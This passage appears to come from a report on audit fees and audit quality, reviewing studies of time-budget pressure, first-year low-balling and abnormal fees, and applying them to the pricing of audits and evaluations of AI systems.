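An early survey of the eight largest American firms, *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, received answers from 409 auditors. About 85% said they never, very rarely or rarely signed off early, which leaves around 60 people who did it more often. The most common reasons were that the step didn't seem essential and that time was short. Senior staff were the most likely to do it, and they usually gave low risk as the reason.

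Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), in *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, surveyed auditors in New Zealand about signing off early and accepting weak explanations from clients. They found a strong link between budget pressure and signing off early, but in their sample junior staff cut corners more often. The disagreement about which ranks cut corners more may only reflect who was willing to admit it.

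A more recent British survey found less corner-cutting and more under-reporting of hours. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, sent 167 questionnaires to staff at the four largest audit firms and got 145 usable answers. Respondents admitted knowingly under-reporting their time when budgets were tight, mostly by recording billable hours as non-billable or by working in their own time. They gave no clear sign that they skipped steps, and they said they would not claim to have done a check that they hadn't done.

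Respondents also said that firms didn't book enough time. One senior auditor said bookings usually covered fieldwork but left out review, coaching, meetings and writing up the file. Respondents tended to agree that early sign-off happened mainly in low-risk areas.

These answers may be too flattering, because Nehme and colleagues ran the survey in collaboration with the firms, and few people will tell a researcher that they faked a test. But the hidden hours are believable, and they can make later audits worse. Suppose a team works 12 days and records 10. The firm thinks the audit was profitable and bases next year's fee on 10 days. If next year's team works only the 10 budgeted days, the chance of finding the fault in the example drops from 70% to 63%, even though nobody decided to do a worse audit. Hidden hours also make records of audit time less accurate, which is a problem for any study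 that relies on them.

Experiments that Nehme and colleagues review suggest that pressure affects judgment as well as effort. Houston found in 1999 that auditors planning a job added less time for a risky client when they were under fee pressure. In a 2004 study by Coram and others, time pressure led auditors to accept doubtful evidence, but they cut their samples mainly when the risk of error was low. Cutting work in low-risk areas is sensible if the auditor has judged the risk correctly, but this is hard to do for AI systems because a company may not know which of its models are risky.

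Tight budgets seem to harm audit quality more than tight deadlines do. In the *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, senior auditors reported deadline pressure more often, but both senior and junior auditors linked budget pressure more closely with reduced quality. The fee mostly determines the budget, so a low fee is a concern even when the schedule is generous.

The problem could be worse in AI evaluation than in accounting because skipped work may be harder to notice. Accountants follow a standard list of steps, so a reviewer may notice if one is missing. AI evaluators often design their own tests, and nobody may notice if they run 200 test prompts instead of 2,000.

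### Audit firms and the end of the hourly rate

AI is changing how long audits take, and audit firms are rethinking what they charge for. EY put AI agents into its audit platform in April 2026 and expects them to support every stage of an audit by 2028. Paul Goodhew, who leads EY's work on assurance innovation, told the journalist Christopher Alkan that the firm expects pricing to move from an hourly rate to models based on "risk, complexity, value and technology". Charles Weinstein, head of the accounting group Eisner, expects firms to rely less on hourly billing within six to 18 months and offer more subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Eisner Advisory Group CEO Forecasts Shift Beyond Hourly Fees Within 18 Months* (2026).

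Faster tools give auditors a reason to move from day rates to fixed fees. Tim Williams, a pricing consultant, asked Gary Anders, who wrote about the question for CPA Australia, "Are we going to bill by the nanosecond?" Suppose AI tools double the speed at which an auditor finds faults, so that k rises from 0.1 to 0.2. An 86% chance of finding the fault now takes 10 days instead of 20. At $1,200 a day, the auditor's income from the job falls from $24,000 to $12,000, and its margin over costs falls from $8,000 to $4,000. An auditor on a fixed fee would be paid the same amount and keep the time it saved.

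The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes companies demanding that Accenture and the four largest accounting firms pass on savings, though for consulting, not audits. Angela Hecimovic of the University of Sydney, who has interviewed auditors about AI, told Anders that some think they can charge more because AI lets them offer more, such as better fraud detection, while others are hesitant. She expects clients to ask for savings once they see that an audit uses less labour. *If AI Cut the Hours, What Are Clients Actually Paying For?* (de la Fe, 2026) argues that accountants should pass savings on openly and tell clients what the AI did.

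So far, clients don't seem to be getting the savings from AI. Hood (2026) reported in *Audit* that audit fees were still rising in August 2026 while the number of clients was falling. Fees can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of where the savings have gone.

The audit gets deeper only if auditors spend some of the saved time on more checks, and in the example they do. With k at 0.2 and L at $16,000, an auditor on a fixed fee still works about seven days, but the chance of finding the fault rises from 50% to 75%. With L at $40,000, the auditor works about 11 or 12 days instead of 16, and the chance rises from 80% to 90%. In the second case, a client who judged the audit by its hours would think it had got worse, although it was deeper.

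This hopeful case assumes that the AI tools are free to run and make no mistakes, unlike the tools METR used on the Hugging Face records. A client can count the days an auditor spends on its premises, but it would struggle to notice if the auditor saved money on computing or checking.

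## Low first-year fees and later audit quality

The first audit of a client usually takes the most work, because the auditor has to learn how the client operates, yet auditors often seem to charge less for it than for later audits. American legislators and regulators have worried since the 1970s that an auditor who is losing money on the first audit will skimp on it, and so be less likely to find a serious fault. They also worry that the auditor will then go easy on the client for years to win the money back, and so be less likely to report a serious fault.

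### DeAngelo's model of the first bid

Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that competition leads auditors to set low first-year fees, a practice called low-balling. A sitting auditor has already paid to learn about the client, so it can do next year's audit more cheaply than any rival. Changing auditors also costs the client something, such as staff time spent explaining its systems. The sitting auditor can therefore charge more than its costs and still keep the client. Auditors bidding for a new client know this, so they are willing to give up some of the later profit to win the contract.

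Suppose an audit costs the auditor $130,000 in the first year and $100,000 in each later year. The auditor can charge $120,000 a year once it is established, and the client stays for three years. The auditor discounts future money at 10% a year, so it values $110 next year the same as $100 today. The lowest first fee that doesn't lose money overall is:

break-even first fee = 130,000 − 20,000/1.1 − 20,000/1.1² ≈ $95,000

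| Year | Auditor's cost | Fee | Profit | Value of that profit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,000 | $95,289 | −$34,711 | −$34,711 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $18,182 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $16,529 |

The last column adds up to zero. An auditor that bid $110,000 would make a profit over the three years, so a rival could undercut it. If enough auditors compete, the first fee ends up near $95,000, which is 27% below the cost of the work.

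The client would gain little by leaving after the first year. At the start of the second year, a new auditor's costs for the remaining two years are worth about $221,000, while staying costs the client about $229,000. So the client stays if switching would cost it more than about $8,000 in staff time and disruption. If switching were free, the sitting auditor would have to lower its later fees, and auditors would have less reason to discount the first-year fee.

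The argument depends on the first audit costing more to carry out than later ones. Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. They also thought the model too mechanical, since it does little to explain why clients might want different kinds of audit.

### Why the first-year loss shouldn't matter

DeAngelo thought the later profit, but not the first-year loss, could threaten the auditor's independence. Suppose the auditor finds a serious fault at the start of the second year, and the client hints that it will leave if the auditor reports the fault. The auditor has already lost the $35,000 whatever it does, but if the client leaves, it will lose two years of profit, worth about $38,000 at that point.

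The auditor would have the same $38,000 to lose if a law had required it to charge the full $130,000 in the first year. On this argument, a ban on low-balling mainly moves $35,000 from the client to the auditor. The Texas accountancy board has imposed such a ban statewide (Krishnan and Tanyi 2020, *Does Regulating Audit Pricing Enhance Audit Quality*).

Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, make the same point against regulators, who worry mainly that auditors will want to recoup their losses. A rational auditor would ignore money it can't get back, but people often don't. A partner who has promised colleagues that a client will pay off by the third year may be reluctant to upset that client.

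The sunk-cost argument also doesn't cover the first audit. In DeAngelo's model, the auditor does $130,000 of work for $95,000 because it treats the difference as an investment. But a manager whose time budget is based on the $95,000 fee can do only 73% of that work. A ban on low first-year fees could improve the first audit, even if it did nothing for independence in later years.

### Dye's objection

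*Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) attributes low-balling to its effect on what auditors are willing to attest, rather than to the difference in cost between first and later audits. Unlike DeAngelo, Dye did not assume that the sitting auditor would keep the profit from later audits, and a client with enough bargaining power can hold their fee down to cost.

On this view, a client that pays its auditor more than the work costs is probably hoping for something in return, such as a friendlier report. This can work while investors don't know the fee. If companies have to publish their fees, investors can see that the fee is suspiciously high and will trust the auditor's opinion less, so the client has no reason to overpay. In the example, the later fee then falls to $100,000, the later profit disappears, and the break-even first fee rises back to $130,000.

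Publishing the fee can do this only roughly, because investors see the fee but not what the audit cost to perform. A fee of $120,000 looks the same whether that cost was $100,000 or $118,000. Dye's argument can still be tested, because it implies that first-year discounts should be common where fees are private and rare where they are public.

### How common the discounts are

The early evidence fits Dye fairly well. American companies did not have to publish audit fees in the 1980s, and studies from that period by Simon and Francis and by Ettredge and Greenberg put the first-year discount at about 25%. In Australia, where companies did publish their fees, Craswell and Francis found discounts only when a client moved up from a smaller audit firm to one of the eight largest. Those discounts look more like introductory offers on a better product.

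Later evidence from other countries fits less well. British companies also published their fees, yet Gregory and Collier's *Audit Fees And Auditor Change* (1996) found first-year price cuts and later recovery in data for 1991. Listed German companies have had to publish fees since 2005, and *Effects of Initial Audit Fee Discounts on Audit Quality* (2013) reports systematic first-year cuts in 992 company-year observations from 2005 to 2011.

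In the United States, some of the apparent discount comes from the way companies report fees. A company that changes auditors has to publish only what it paid the auditor who signed the accounts. If the change happens in September, the old auditor has already reviewed the first two quarters, so the new auditor's fee covers only the rest of the year's work and looks low even if the new auditor gave no discount.

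Barua and colleagues identified 34 studies of American audit fees published between 2011 and 2018, 27 of which reported significant discounts. They asked the researchers how they had measured the fee and got usable answers about 31 of the studies. Of those 31, 27 had counted only one auditor's fee in the year a company changed auditors, and 23 of these found a discount. The other four had added the two auditors' fees where companies published both. Two of the four found a discount, and one found that fees were higher.

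Barua and colleagues then examined 46,970 yearly observations of American companies from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 first audits. The usual method showed a large first-year discount, which disappeared under each of three corrections. Where companies published both auditors' fees, the total was about 6.5% higher than in a year without a change, probably because the new auditor had to repeat some of the old one's work. The new auditor's fee in its first full year was no different from other auditors' fees. After adjusting for the new auditor's start date, they estimated its first-year fee at about 15% above normal.

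The 15% is the least certain of these results. It estimates what an auditor would have charged if hired on the first day of the year, but only 17% of the changes happened in the first quarter. If it is roughly right, though, it also partly answers Simunic and Stein, since auditors probably charge more for first audits because those audits cost more to do.

This correction changes how to read some well-known figures. In 2014, James Doty, then chair of the US audit regulator, pointed to 418 large companies that had changed auditors between 2006 and 2011. According to Financial Executives International's *Audit Fees, Quality Are PCAOB Chair's Top Concern*, 62% of them reported lower fees in the first year, while fees in the wider group of companies rose and fell about equally often. Some of those lower fees may have been bills for only part of a year.

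The correction can't explain every discount. The 1980s studies predate the American rules on publishing fees and reviewing quarterly accounts. In Iran, a new auditor does both the half-year and the year-end work, so its fee covers the whole year. *Regulation and Audit Fees for Initial Audit Engagements*, by Mohammad Rezaei, Dolatzarei and colleagues (2026), still found discounts there, in 1,215 yearly observations from 2006 to 2019. They argue that DeAngelo's model can't explain these discounts because listed Iranian companies have had to change auditors every four years since 2012, which leaves too little time to recover the loss. That claim seems too strong, since two profitable years were enough to justify a 27% discount in the example above.

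They are more convincing on bargaining power. Discounts shrank after Iran's securities regulator began ranking audit firms in 2013, which gave the top firms a label that clients valued. They also cite a 2006 study by Ghosh and Lustgarten in which clients got 24% off in competitive sectors but only 4% in sectors with few auditors. *Auditor Bargaining Power and Audit Fee Lowballing* also reports smaller discounts from auditors who specialise in the client's industry. So the discount seems to depend a lot on how easily the client could switch auditors.

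### Whether cheaper first audits are worse

Most studies have found no clear harm. The German study found no difference in audit quality between first and later years. Barua and colleagues identified first-year fees that were below what their model predicted, after correcting for part-year work. They found no evidence that the discounted first audits were worse, judging by later corrections to the accounts, warnings that the company might fail, reports of weak internal controls and abnormal accruals.

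Perhaps harm appears only when the discount is large. *Audit fee lowballing* (Cho, Kwon and Krishnan, 2021) counted a first audit as low-balled only if the fee was discounted by at least 30%. The auditors tended to recover the money by raising fees in later years, as DeAngelo's model predicts, but the paper found no significant link between this recovery and later audit quality. The recovery is hard to interpret without a correction for part-year fees, because a part-year bill of $70,000 followed by a full-year bill of $100,000 looks like a 30% discount that the auditor later recovered.

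Other evidence is less reassuring. In 2011, the American regulator attributed the high failure rate of first audits to unrealistic prices, according to Mohammad Rezaei and colleagues. Inspections can catch thin work that studies of the accounts would miss, but a new auditor could also fail an inspection because it is unfamiliar with the client, whatever the fee. Researchers have also found some signs that low-balling harms audits mainly when the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, has no accounting expert.

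A 2015 Chinese study by Huang and others, which Barua and colleagues describe, helps to separate the effect of a low fee from the effect of the auditor not knowing the client. Regulators were more likely to penalise auditors for audits with a first-year discount, and the clients manipulated their profits more, but only when the partners who signed the accounts changed along with the audit firm. A plausible explanation is that a partner who brings a client to a new firm already knows the client, so the lower fee reflects work that the partner doesn't need to repeat, whereas a new partner has to learn about the client on the reduced budget.

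In a 2024 study of 32,000 audits in India, partners with more years in the client's industry charged less in the first year and did higher-quality work, according to Accounting Today's *Audit fee lowballing doesn't pay off*. Birendra Mishra, one of the researchers, said that experienced partners could offer a competitive first price without needing large increases later. He warned that auditors who discount to make up for inexperience may concentrate on recovering their costs. Well-run companies may be more likely to pick experienced partners, which would make those partners look better than they are.

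These results conflict partly because a discounted fee isn't necessarily below cost. Suppose the normal fee is $120,000 and a new auditor charges $102,000, a 15% discount. If the auditor already knows the industry and can do the work for $90,000, it makes a profit. Another auditor might charge $138,000, 15% above normal, and still lose money because the first audit costs it $150,000. Researchers who see only fees would count the profitable audit as low-balled and miss the unprofitable one.

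Taking on one more client may also cost an audit firm far less than its average cost per client, because it has to pay its salaried staff and rent its offices anyway. In cost records from regional audit firms, even discounted new clients generally brought in more than they added to costs. An auditor who makes money on a discounted client has little reason to skimp on the audit.

The measures of quality, such as abnormal accruals, are also indirect. In 2015, Stanley, Brandon and McMillan used a narrower test, looking at accruals around analysts' profit forecasts, because a company about to miss a forecast has a motive to push profits up. But this test still measures the client's accounts rather than the auditor's work.

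Small effects are also easy to miss. Suppose half of the 3,102 American first audits had a discount, and 10% of the others later led to corrected accounts. A simple comparison would nearly always detect the effect if discounts raised that rate to 14%, but would miss it about six times out of seven if they raised it to 11%. The German sample is even weaker. If German companies changed auditors as often as American ones, its 992 observations include only about 65 first audits. So these studies make a large average effect unlikely, at least in the United States, but there could easily be a small one.

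### First audits of AI systems

Most AI audit fees are private, so outsiders can't yet tell whether AI auditors low-ball, but some conditions that would encourage it clearly exist. Certification and, from 2028, the Illinois law create yearly repeat work. The time that OpenAI's staff gave to the Hugging Face investigation shows that taking on a new auditor also means work for the client.

We can only infer how much these conditions lower the first price. The 100-person software company in the earlier example needs 12 days for its first ISO/IEC 42001 audit and 4 in each later year. If the certifier normally charges $2,000 a day and its costs are $1,400 a day, the first audit costs it $16,800 and each later visit earns it a profit of $2,400. The profits from the two later visits are worth about $4,200 at the time of the first audit, so the certifier could charge as little as $12,600 for that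 audit and still break even, a little over half its normal price of $24,000.

The discount doesn't have to make this audit shallower, because a certifier that follows the rulebook would still work 12 days and earn about $1,050 for each. But a certifier losing $350 a day has a reason to judge the client to be simple and schedule fewer days.

Clients may also find it easier to leave certifiers than to leave the auditors DeAngelo describes. International accreditation rules generally let a company move a valid certificate to another accredited certifier after a review, without repeating the whole first audit. This makes switching cheap, which keeps later fees down, so certifiers gain less from winning a client with a low first price.

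Evaluators of frontier models are probably in the opposite position. A developer that switched evaluators would have to repeat much of the work of setting up secure access and teaching the evaluator's staff how its internal systems work. That should make later years quite profitable for the existing evaluator. But there are few evaluators and they are short of staff, so a developer can't easily get them to compete on price. The 4% discount in sectors with few auditors seems a better guide than the 24% in competitive ones.

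This may change as the Illinois requirement approaches. A firm that wins a developer's first legally required audit could expect to keep the work for years, and large accounting firms could afford to lose money on that first audit. If several of them enter the market at once, initial fees could fall well below cost. Buyers would have trouble telling whether a low fee reflected underpricing or efficiency, since there is no long record of what such audits cost.

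Automated testing strengthens the current auditor's advantage. Suppose an auditor spends $40,000 building tests for a company's AI agents and $5,000 running them each quarter. A rival would have to spend the $40,000 again, unless the contract lets the client share the tests. Even then, the rival might not want to use them, because they would leave out whatever the first auditor had overlooked.

A shallow first audit may therefore do more lasting damage in AI than in accounting. In later years, auditors mostly check what has changed since the first audit and recheck the weaknesses found then. If the first auditor never identified a risky internal model, auditors are unlikely to discover it during a four-day visit the next year. The studies of financial audits mostly show what happened to companies' accounts, so they would not reveal this problem.

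### Cheap audits that win other work

An auditor can also recover a first-year loss by selling the client other services. The SEC worried in 2000 that audit firms were using audits as "loss leaders to be made up for with more lucrative consulting contracts". It thought auditors would conclude that their firm valued audits less than consulting, and that this would weaken the people in the firm who cared most about doing audits well.

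Cho and colleagues found little sign in first-year fees that auditors discount audits to sell other services. Auditors who earned more from other services in the first year were less likely to have given a discount of 30% or more. But a firm that discounts an audit to win a client might expect to sell the other services later. US law has also barred auditors since 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, so the finding is weak evidence about a market where auditors are freer to sell both.

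Large accounting firms sell both AI assurance and advice on AI, and some smaller firms combine audits with software for managing AI risks. These firms could sell cheap audits to win other business, but showing that any particular firm does so would require data on its prices and costs.

A firm might charge less for an audit than it costs to perform if audit clients go on to buy its other products. Suppose a bias audit costs the auditor $15,000, and the auditor charges the client $5,000. The auditor also sells monitoring software that earns a profit of $40,000 a year per customer, and one in three audit clients buys it. The auditor loses $10,000 on each audit but gains an average of about $13,000 in software profit in the first year alone.

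By DeAngelo's reasoning, the $10,000 loss is harmless once the auditor has made it, but the software profit isn't. An auditor that sells only audits might lose a few thousand dollars a year by reporting a fault, while this auditor could lose over $40,000 a year once the client has bought the software. Charging full price for a later audit wouldn't remove the pressure not to report faults.

Selling advice can also make an auditor search harder for faults, because a firm that charges to fix them has a good reason to find them and to describe them to the client as urgent. It has less reason to include them in a report that others will read, especially after the client has paid for the repair. The client might then privately receive a long list of problems, while its customers see a certificate that mentions none of them.

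## What fee cuts did to the quality of financial audits

As well as first-year discounts, some low fees come from clients bargaining down the price of later audits, especially when money is tight. Accounting researchers have studied whether those audits are worse. They can't just compare fees, because $500,000 could be generous for a chain of shops and far too little for a bank with branches in thirty countries.

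### Estimating the normal fee

Researchers start by predicting what each company would normally pay. They take thousands of published fees and fit an equation like this one:

ln(fee) = a + b₁ × ln(assets) + b₂ × complexity + b₃ × risk + abnormal fee

The abnormal fee is the part of the actual fee that the client's size, complexity and risk don't explain. The equation uses natural logarithms (ln) to compare fees by proportion instead of by dollars, so a 10% discount counts the same for a small company and a large one.

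Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2019), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, measured risk partly by whether the client had made a loss. Among companies that had just changed auditors, those with a loss paid about 21% more than otherwise similar companies with a profit (a coefficient of 0.194).

If the equation predicts a fee of $1 million and the client pays $800,000, the abnormal fee is ln(0.8), or about −0.22, which corresponds to a 20% discount. If the client won that discount by bargaining, the auditor was under fee pressure.

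In *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?*, Choi, Kim and Zang (2010) used about twenty client characteristics to predict audit fees and explained 81% of the variation. Even so, the middle half of their companies paid anywhere from 27% less than predicted to 37% more.

Researchers then test whether the abnormal fee goes with signs of a poor audit:

chance of a restatement = c + d × abnormal fee + other client characteristics

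If d is negative, cheaper audits were associated with more restatements (corrections to published accounts). Some studies use abnormal accruals instead of restatements, or check whether profits just reach analysts' forecasts suspiciously often.

### Evidence on low fees

The 2008 recession gave many companies a reason to ask for lower audit fees. Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014), in *Fee pressure and audit quality*, measured fee pressure as the normal fee minus the actual fee. Companies that had put more pressure on their fees were more likely to have misstatements in their audited 2008 accounts. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported on an early draft that covered nearly 2,000 companies. Almost half had won a fee cut in 2008, including some whose falling profits or growing complexity would normally have raised the fee. In that draft, the harm appeared among clients of smaller audit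 firms.

The fee cuts may not have caused all of the extra misstatements. A recession also gives managers more bad news to hide, and a company desperate enough to demand a lower audit fee may also inflate its profits.

Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor (2012) found in *Abnormal Audit Fees and Restatements* that companies with lower abnormal fees were more likely to restate their accounts later. This result held after accounting for the quality of each company's internal controls, which matters because companies with weak controls tend to pay more and make more mistakes. The sample was clients of the four largest audit firms from 2004 to 2007, so low fees may be a problem at large firms too.

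Blankley and colleagues concluded that the auditors had either done too little work or underestimated the risk. An auditor who underestimates a client's risk will charge less and work less even if the client never asked for a discount, and paying that auditor more wouldn't correct the mistake.

Korea, like Greece, has records of audit hours as well as fees. *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (Behrend, Khan and colleagues, 2020) used the Korean records for 2003 to 2012 to find fees that were low for the hours worked. Companies that paid such fees had larger abnormal accruals and more often met or beat analysts' forecasts, whether their auditors had worked unusually long or unusually short hours.

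Behrend and colleagues suggest that audit firms responded to low fees by sending less experienced staff, who would work the usual number of hours but notice less. The records from those years don't show how senior the staff were, so this is only a plausible guess. AI evaluators could make a similar saving by analysing records with a cheaper model, and a client who checked only the number of days worked wouldn't notice.

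Low fees may also lead audit offices to focus on other work. Beardsley, Lassila and Omer, in *How Do Audit Firms Respond to Fee Pressure?*, found that audit offices under fee pressure increased their sales of non-audit services and that their clients had more misstatements. Growth in non-audit services was associated with more misstatements only at offices under fee pressure, so selling these services may do the most harm when audit fees are low. The study covered 561 offices from 2004 to 2013, according to the University of Notre Dame's *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer*.

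### Evidence on high fees

Choi and colleagues found that, among companies that paid more than predicted, higher fees were associated with larger abnormal accruals, a sign of worse audits. They used 9,815 yearly observations of American companies from 2000 to 2003. The coefficient linking the abnormal fee to the size of abnormal accruals was 0.0279, so a company that paid 37% above normal had abnormal accruals larger by about 0.9% of its assets than one that paid the normal fee. This difference is modest, since the average for all companies was about 12% of assets.

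Choi and colleagues interpret a high fee as an incentive for the auditor to give in to the client, in line with Dye's argument about overpaid auditors. They cite an estimate that Enron paid two and a half times its normal audit fee in 2000, the year before it collapsed.

They also report that unusually low fees had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The coefficient for companies that paid less than predicted was −0.0376, so abnormal accruals grew as fees fell further below normal. By that estimate, a company that paid 27% below normal would have had abnormal accruals larger by about 1.2% of its assets, a bigger effect than the one for unusually high fees.

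A German study by Krauß, Pronobis and Zülch, also called *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, examined 2,334 yearly observations from 2005 to 2010. Companies that paid unusually high fees again had larger abnormal accruals. Those that paid unusually low fees mostly did not, but they had more restatements and more often reported profits that just met analysts' forecasts.

The problem with high fees appeared in 2005 to 2007 and disappeared in 2008 to 2010, after Germany strengthened the enforcement of accounting rules and the oversight of auditors. If the reforms caused the change, a greater risk of exposure can stop a well-paid auditor from giving way to a client. But the later period also includes the financial crisis, and Krauß and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

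The measures so far mostly describe the client's accounts. An Australian paper with the same title, *Abnormal audit fees and audit quality*, also examined whether auditors warned that a struggling company might not survive. Auditors became less likely to give this warning as fees rose further above normal. The warning is closer to a direct test of reporting, since a company's financial distress is often visible to everyone and the auditor mainly has to be willing to mention it.

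### What a high fee pays for

A high fee might pay for extra work, which should improve the audit, or for the auditor's compliance, which should make it worse. It might also reflect a difficult client. Moon and colleagues cite Doogar and others, who found that a company's unusually high or low fee tends to persist after it changes auditors. In Moon and colleagues' own data, roughly half of the client-specific difference carried over to the new auditor. A private arrangement with one auditor should end when that auditor leaves, so much of the difference probably comes from the client's books being harder or easier to audit than the equation assumes.

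Moon and colleagues also separated two reasons why a client might pay more than predicted. Its auditor may charge all clients more than other firms would, or the client may pay more than its auditor usually charges for similar work. If firm A charges comparable clients 10% more than firm B, that 10% is A's auditor premium. If one of A's clients pays another 15% on top, Moon and colleagues count the 15% separately.

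The sample covered 29,440 yearly observations of American companies from 2006 to 2014, and about 3.4% of the audited accounts later had to be restated. The total abnormal fee had no significant link with restatements, but the auditor premium did. Its coefficient in the main test was −0.028, which corresponds to a restatement rate of about 2.5% instead of 3.4% for an auditor about 38% (one standard deviation) more expensive than average. Across the tests, the same difference in premium corresponded to a restatement rate 16% to 26% lower than usual.

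Paying the same auditor more brought no such benefit. The client-specific part of the fee had no significant link with restatements in two tests and was linked to slightly more restatements in a third. The earlier model of a fixed fee predicts this.

Expensive auditors do not seem to get better results simply by attracting companies with clean accounts. Moon and colleagues found that these auditors' clients had more errors in their unaudited quarterly reports, which suggests that these companies were riskier than average before the audit. The benefit of paying more shrank over the period, as the quality of different auditors converged but their prices did not. It came from differences between large and small firms and among the small ones, and choosing the most expensive of the four largest firms brought no clear gain.

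### Cause and effect

Risky clients distort comparisons of fees, as they do comparisons of hours, so the result depends heavily on how well researchers measure risk. When Moon and colleagues left out one measure of risk, whether the company had reported weak internal controls, higher client-specific fees were associated with more restatements in every test.

Restatements also include only the errors that someone discovers. Suppose thorough auditors leave errors in 4% of accounts and cheap auditors leave them in 8%. If three quarters of the thorough auditors' errors are discovered later, 3% of their clients restate. If only a quarter of the cheap auditors' errors are discovered, because the same auditor returns each year and misses them again, 2% of their clients restate. The cheap audits then appear better although they left twice as many errors. The harm from low fees may therefore be larger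 than these studies suggest.

In their work on audit effort, Lobo and Zhao controlled for risk using the previous year's errors. *On controlling for misstatement risk*, a later paper by Moon and the same colleagues, tested this method on 1,000 simulated companies over 20 years, where the researchers had set the true link between fees and errors. The method made higher fees look more protective than they were, and the distortion was larger when auditors raised their fees more after an error came out. In real data, higher fees went with fewer restatements only among companies whose previous accounts had been wrong. Lobo and Zhao's finding is therefore much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

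The findings still conflict. *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, another American paper, used 3,599 yearly observations from 2010 to 2018 and found that abnormal fees were associated with lower quality, as measured by restatements. Blankley and colleagues had found the reverse with the same measure.

| Study | Audits | Sign of a poor audit | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettredge and colleagues | United States, 2008 | Misstatements | More common where clients had pushed fees further below normal |
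| Blankley and colleagues | Clients of the four largest US firms, 2004–2007 | Restatements | More common where fees were lower |
| Behrend and colleagues | Korea, 2003–2012 | Abnormal accruals, forecasts met | Worse for low fees, no link for high fees |
| Choi and colleagues | United States, 2000–2003 | Abnormal accruals | No clear link for low fees, worse for high fees |
| Krauß and colleagues | Germany, 2005–2010 | Accruals, restatements, forecasts met | More restatements for low fees, worse accruals for high fees until 2008 |
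| Moon and colleagues | United States, 2006–2014 | Restatements | Fewer at expensive auditors, no gain from paying the same auditor more |

Cutting a fee well below normal probably harms audit quality somewhat, at least at smaller audit firms and where auditors face little risk of lawsuits. An unusually high fee is at best weak evidence of a good audit, and sometimes a reason for suspicion. The best evidence that paying more improves quality is that audit firms that charge all their clients more have left fewer errors.

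The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI audits, but the Korean and German studies are probably a better guide than the American ones because AI auditors' legal exposure is closer to that of Korean and German auditors. Korean auditors rarely face lawsuits, and German law limits an auditor's liability for a listed client to €4 million, while American auditors face no limit.

### KPMG's own audit fee

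Clients who want a share of the savings from AI can now cite the example of one of the world's largest audit firms. KPMG International, the umbrella organisation for KPMG's firms worldwide, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI, and threatened to find another auditor if it didn't. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, reports from KPMG's published accounts that the fee fell from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for the 2025 audit. This is a 14% cut in dollars, although KPMG would have paid in pounds.

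KPMG also argued that its books weren't especially complicated and that Grant Thornton had learned them over several years. Both points were presumably already true in 2024. The main changes since then were new technology and a new negotiator for KPMG, a former audit partner who had just become its finance chief.

The abnormal-fee method would be unreliable in this case, because an equation fitted to earlier years would treat the $59,000 cut as fee pressure. If AI saved Grant Thornton that much, the audit could be as deep and as profitable as before. If AI saved only 5% of the old fee, about $21,000, Grant Thornton had to cover the other $38,000 by accepting less profit or cutting back the work. Outsiders can't tell which. As AI changes what audits cost, researchers will find it harder to know what a normal fee is.

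Grant Thornton said that its fees reflect the cost of its people and technology. KPMG said that AI can add costs as well as save them, and that the technology's most powerful effect would probably be to improve audit quality. KPMG has since used AI to audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG said that the AI asked better questions than its accountants and dug deeper into some issues, but people still had to intervene. KPMG has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's right, fees could fall while audits get deeper, which would reverse the pattern in the older studies.

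KPMG's cut isn't typical yet. A survey of the European market published in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen in every country except one. In the United States, the median fee among S&P 500 companies was $7.96 million for 2024, according to *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving, and Financial Leaders See Room*, from FERF, the research arm of Financial Executives International. FERF also surveyed 95 people who work in finance, accounting, governance and auditing, and they split evenly on whether AI had improved audit quality. One respondent's organisation invited bids from rival auditors, got a 25% to 30% reduction and kept its auditor.

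Opinions like these are weak evidence about audit quality. Many respondents worked in the departments being audited, and a finance manager may prefer an audit that raises few awkward questions.

### What a study of AI audits would need

Researchers studying AI audits would first need the fees, which are mostly private. They would also need better predictors of an audit's workload than a company's assets. The number of systems, the harm each could do, the type of access and the amount of computing would probably matter more. Researchers would have to count donated computing as a cost, because otherwise METR's Hugging Face investigation would look like one of the cheapest examinations.

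A study of AI audit pricing would also need a way to find faults that auditors had missed. Waiting for incidents would repeat the problem with restatements, which are so rare that a simple comparison would need about 11,000 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their rate from 3.4% to 2.5%. A separate team would therefore have to retest a random sample of audited systems. If retesting found a missed fault after 20% of normally priced AI audits and 30% of cheap ones, about 600 audits would give the same chance of detecting the difference.

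Certificates and bias audits could reach that number, but 600 audits of frontier developers would take sixty years at ten a year.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could plant a serious fault in a test system, hire auditors to examine separate copies of it, and randomly assign how many days each is paid for. Riskier clients couldn't distort the result because every auditor would examine the same system. In the earlier example, an auditor had a 39% chance of finding the fault in 5 paid days and an 86% chance in 20. If the real difference were that large, an experiment with 13 audits of each length would have an 80% chance of detecting it. At $1,200 a day, the auditors would cost $390,000.

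This experiment would measure only how fees affect the chance of finding a fault. An auditor who knows it is taking part in an experiment has no client to lose, so it has no reason to keep quiet about a fault. To measure reporting, researchers would have to deceive auditors into believing that the client was real and might hire them again.

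## How a fixed price narrows what is examined

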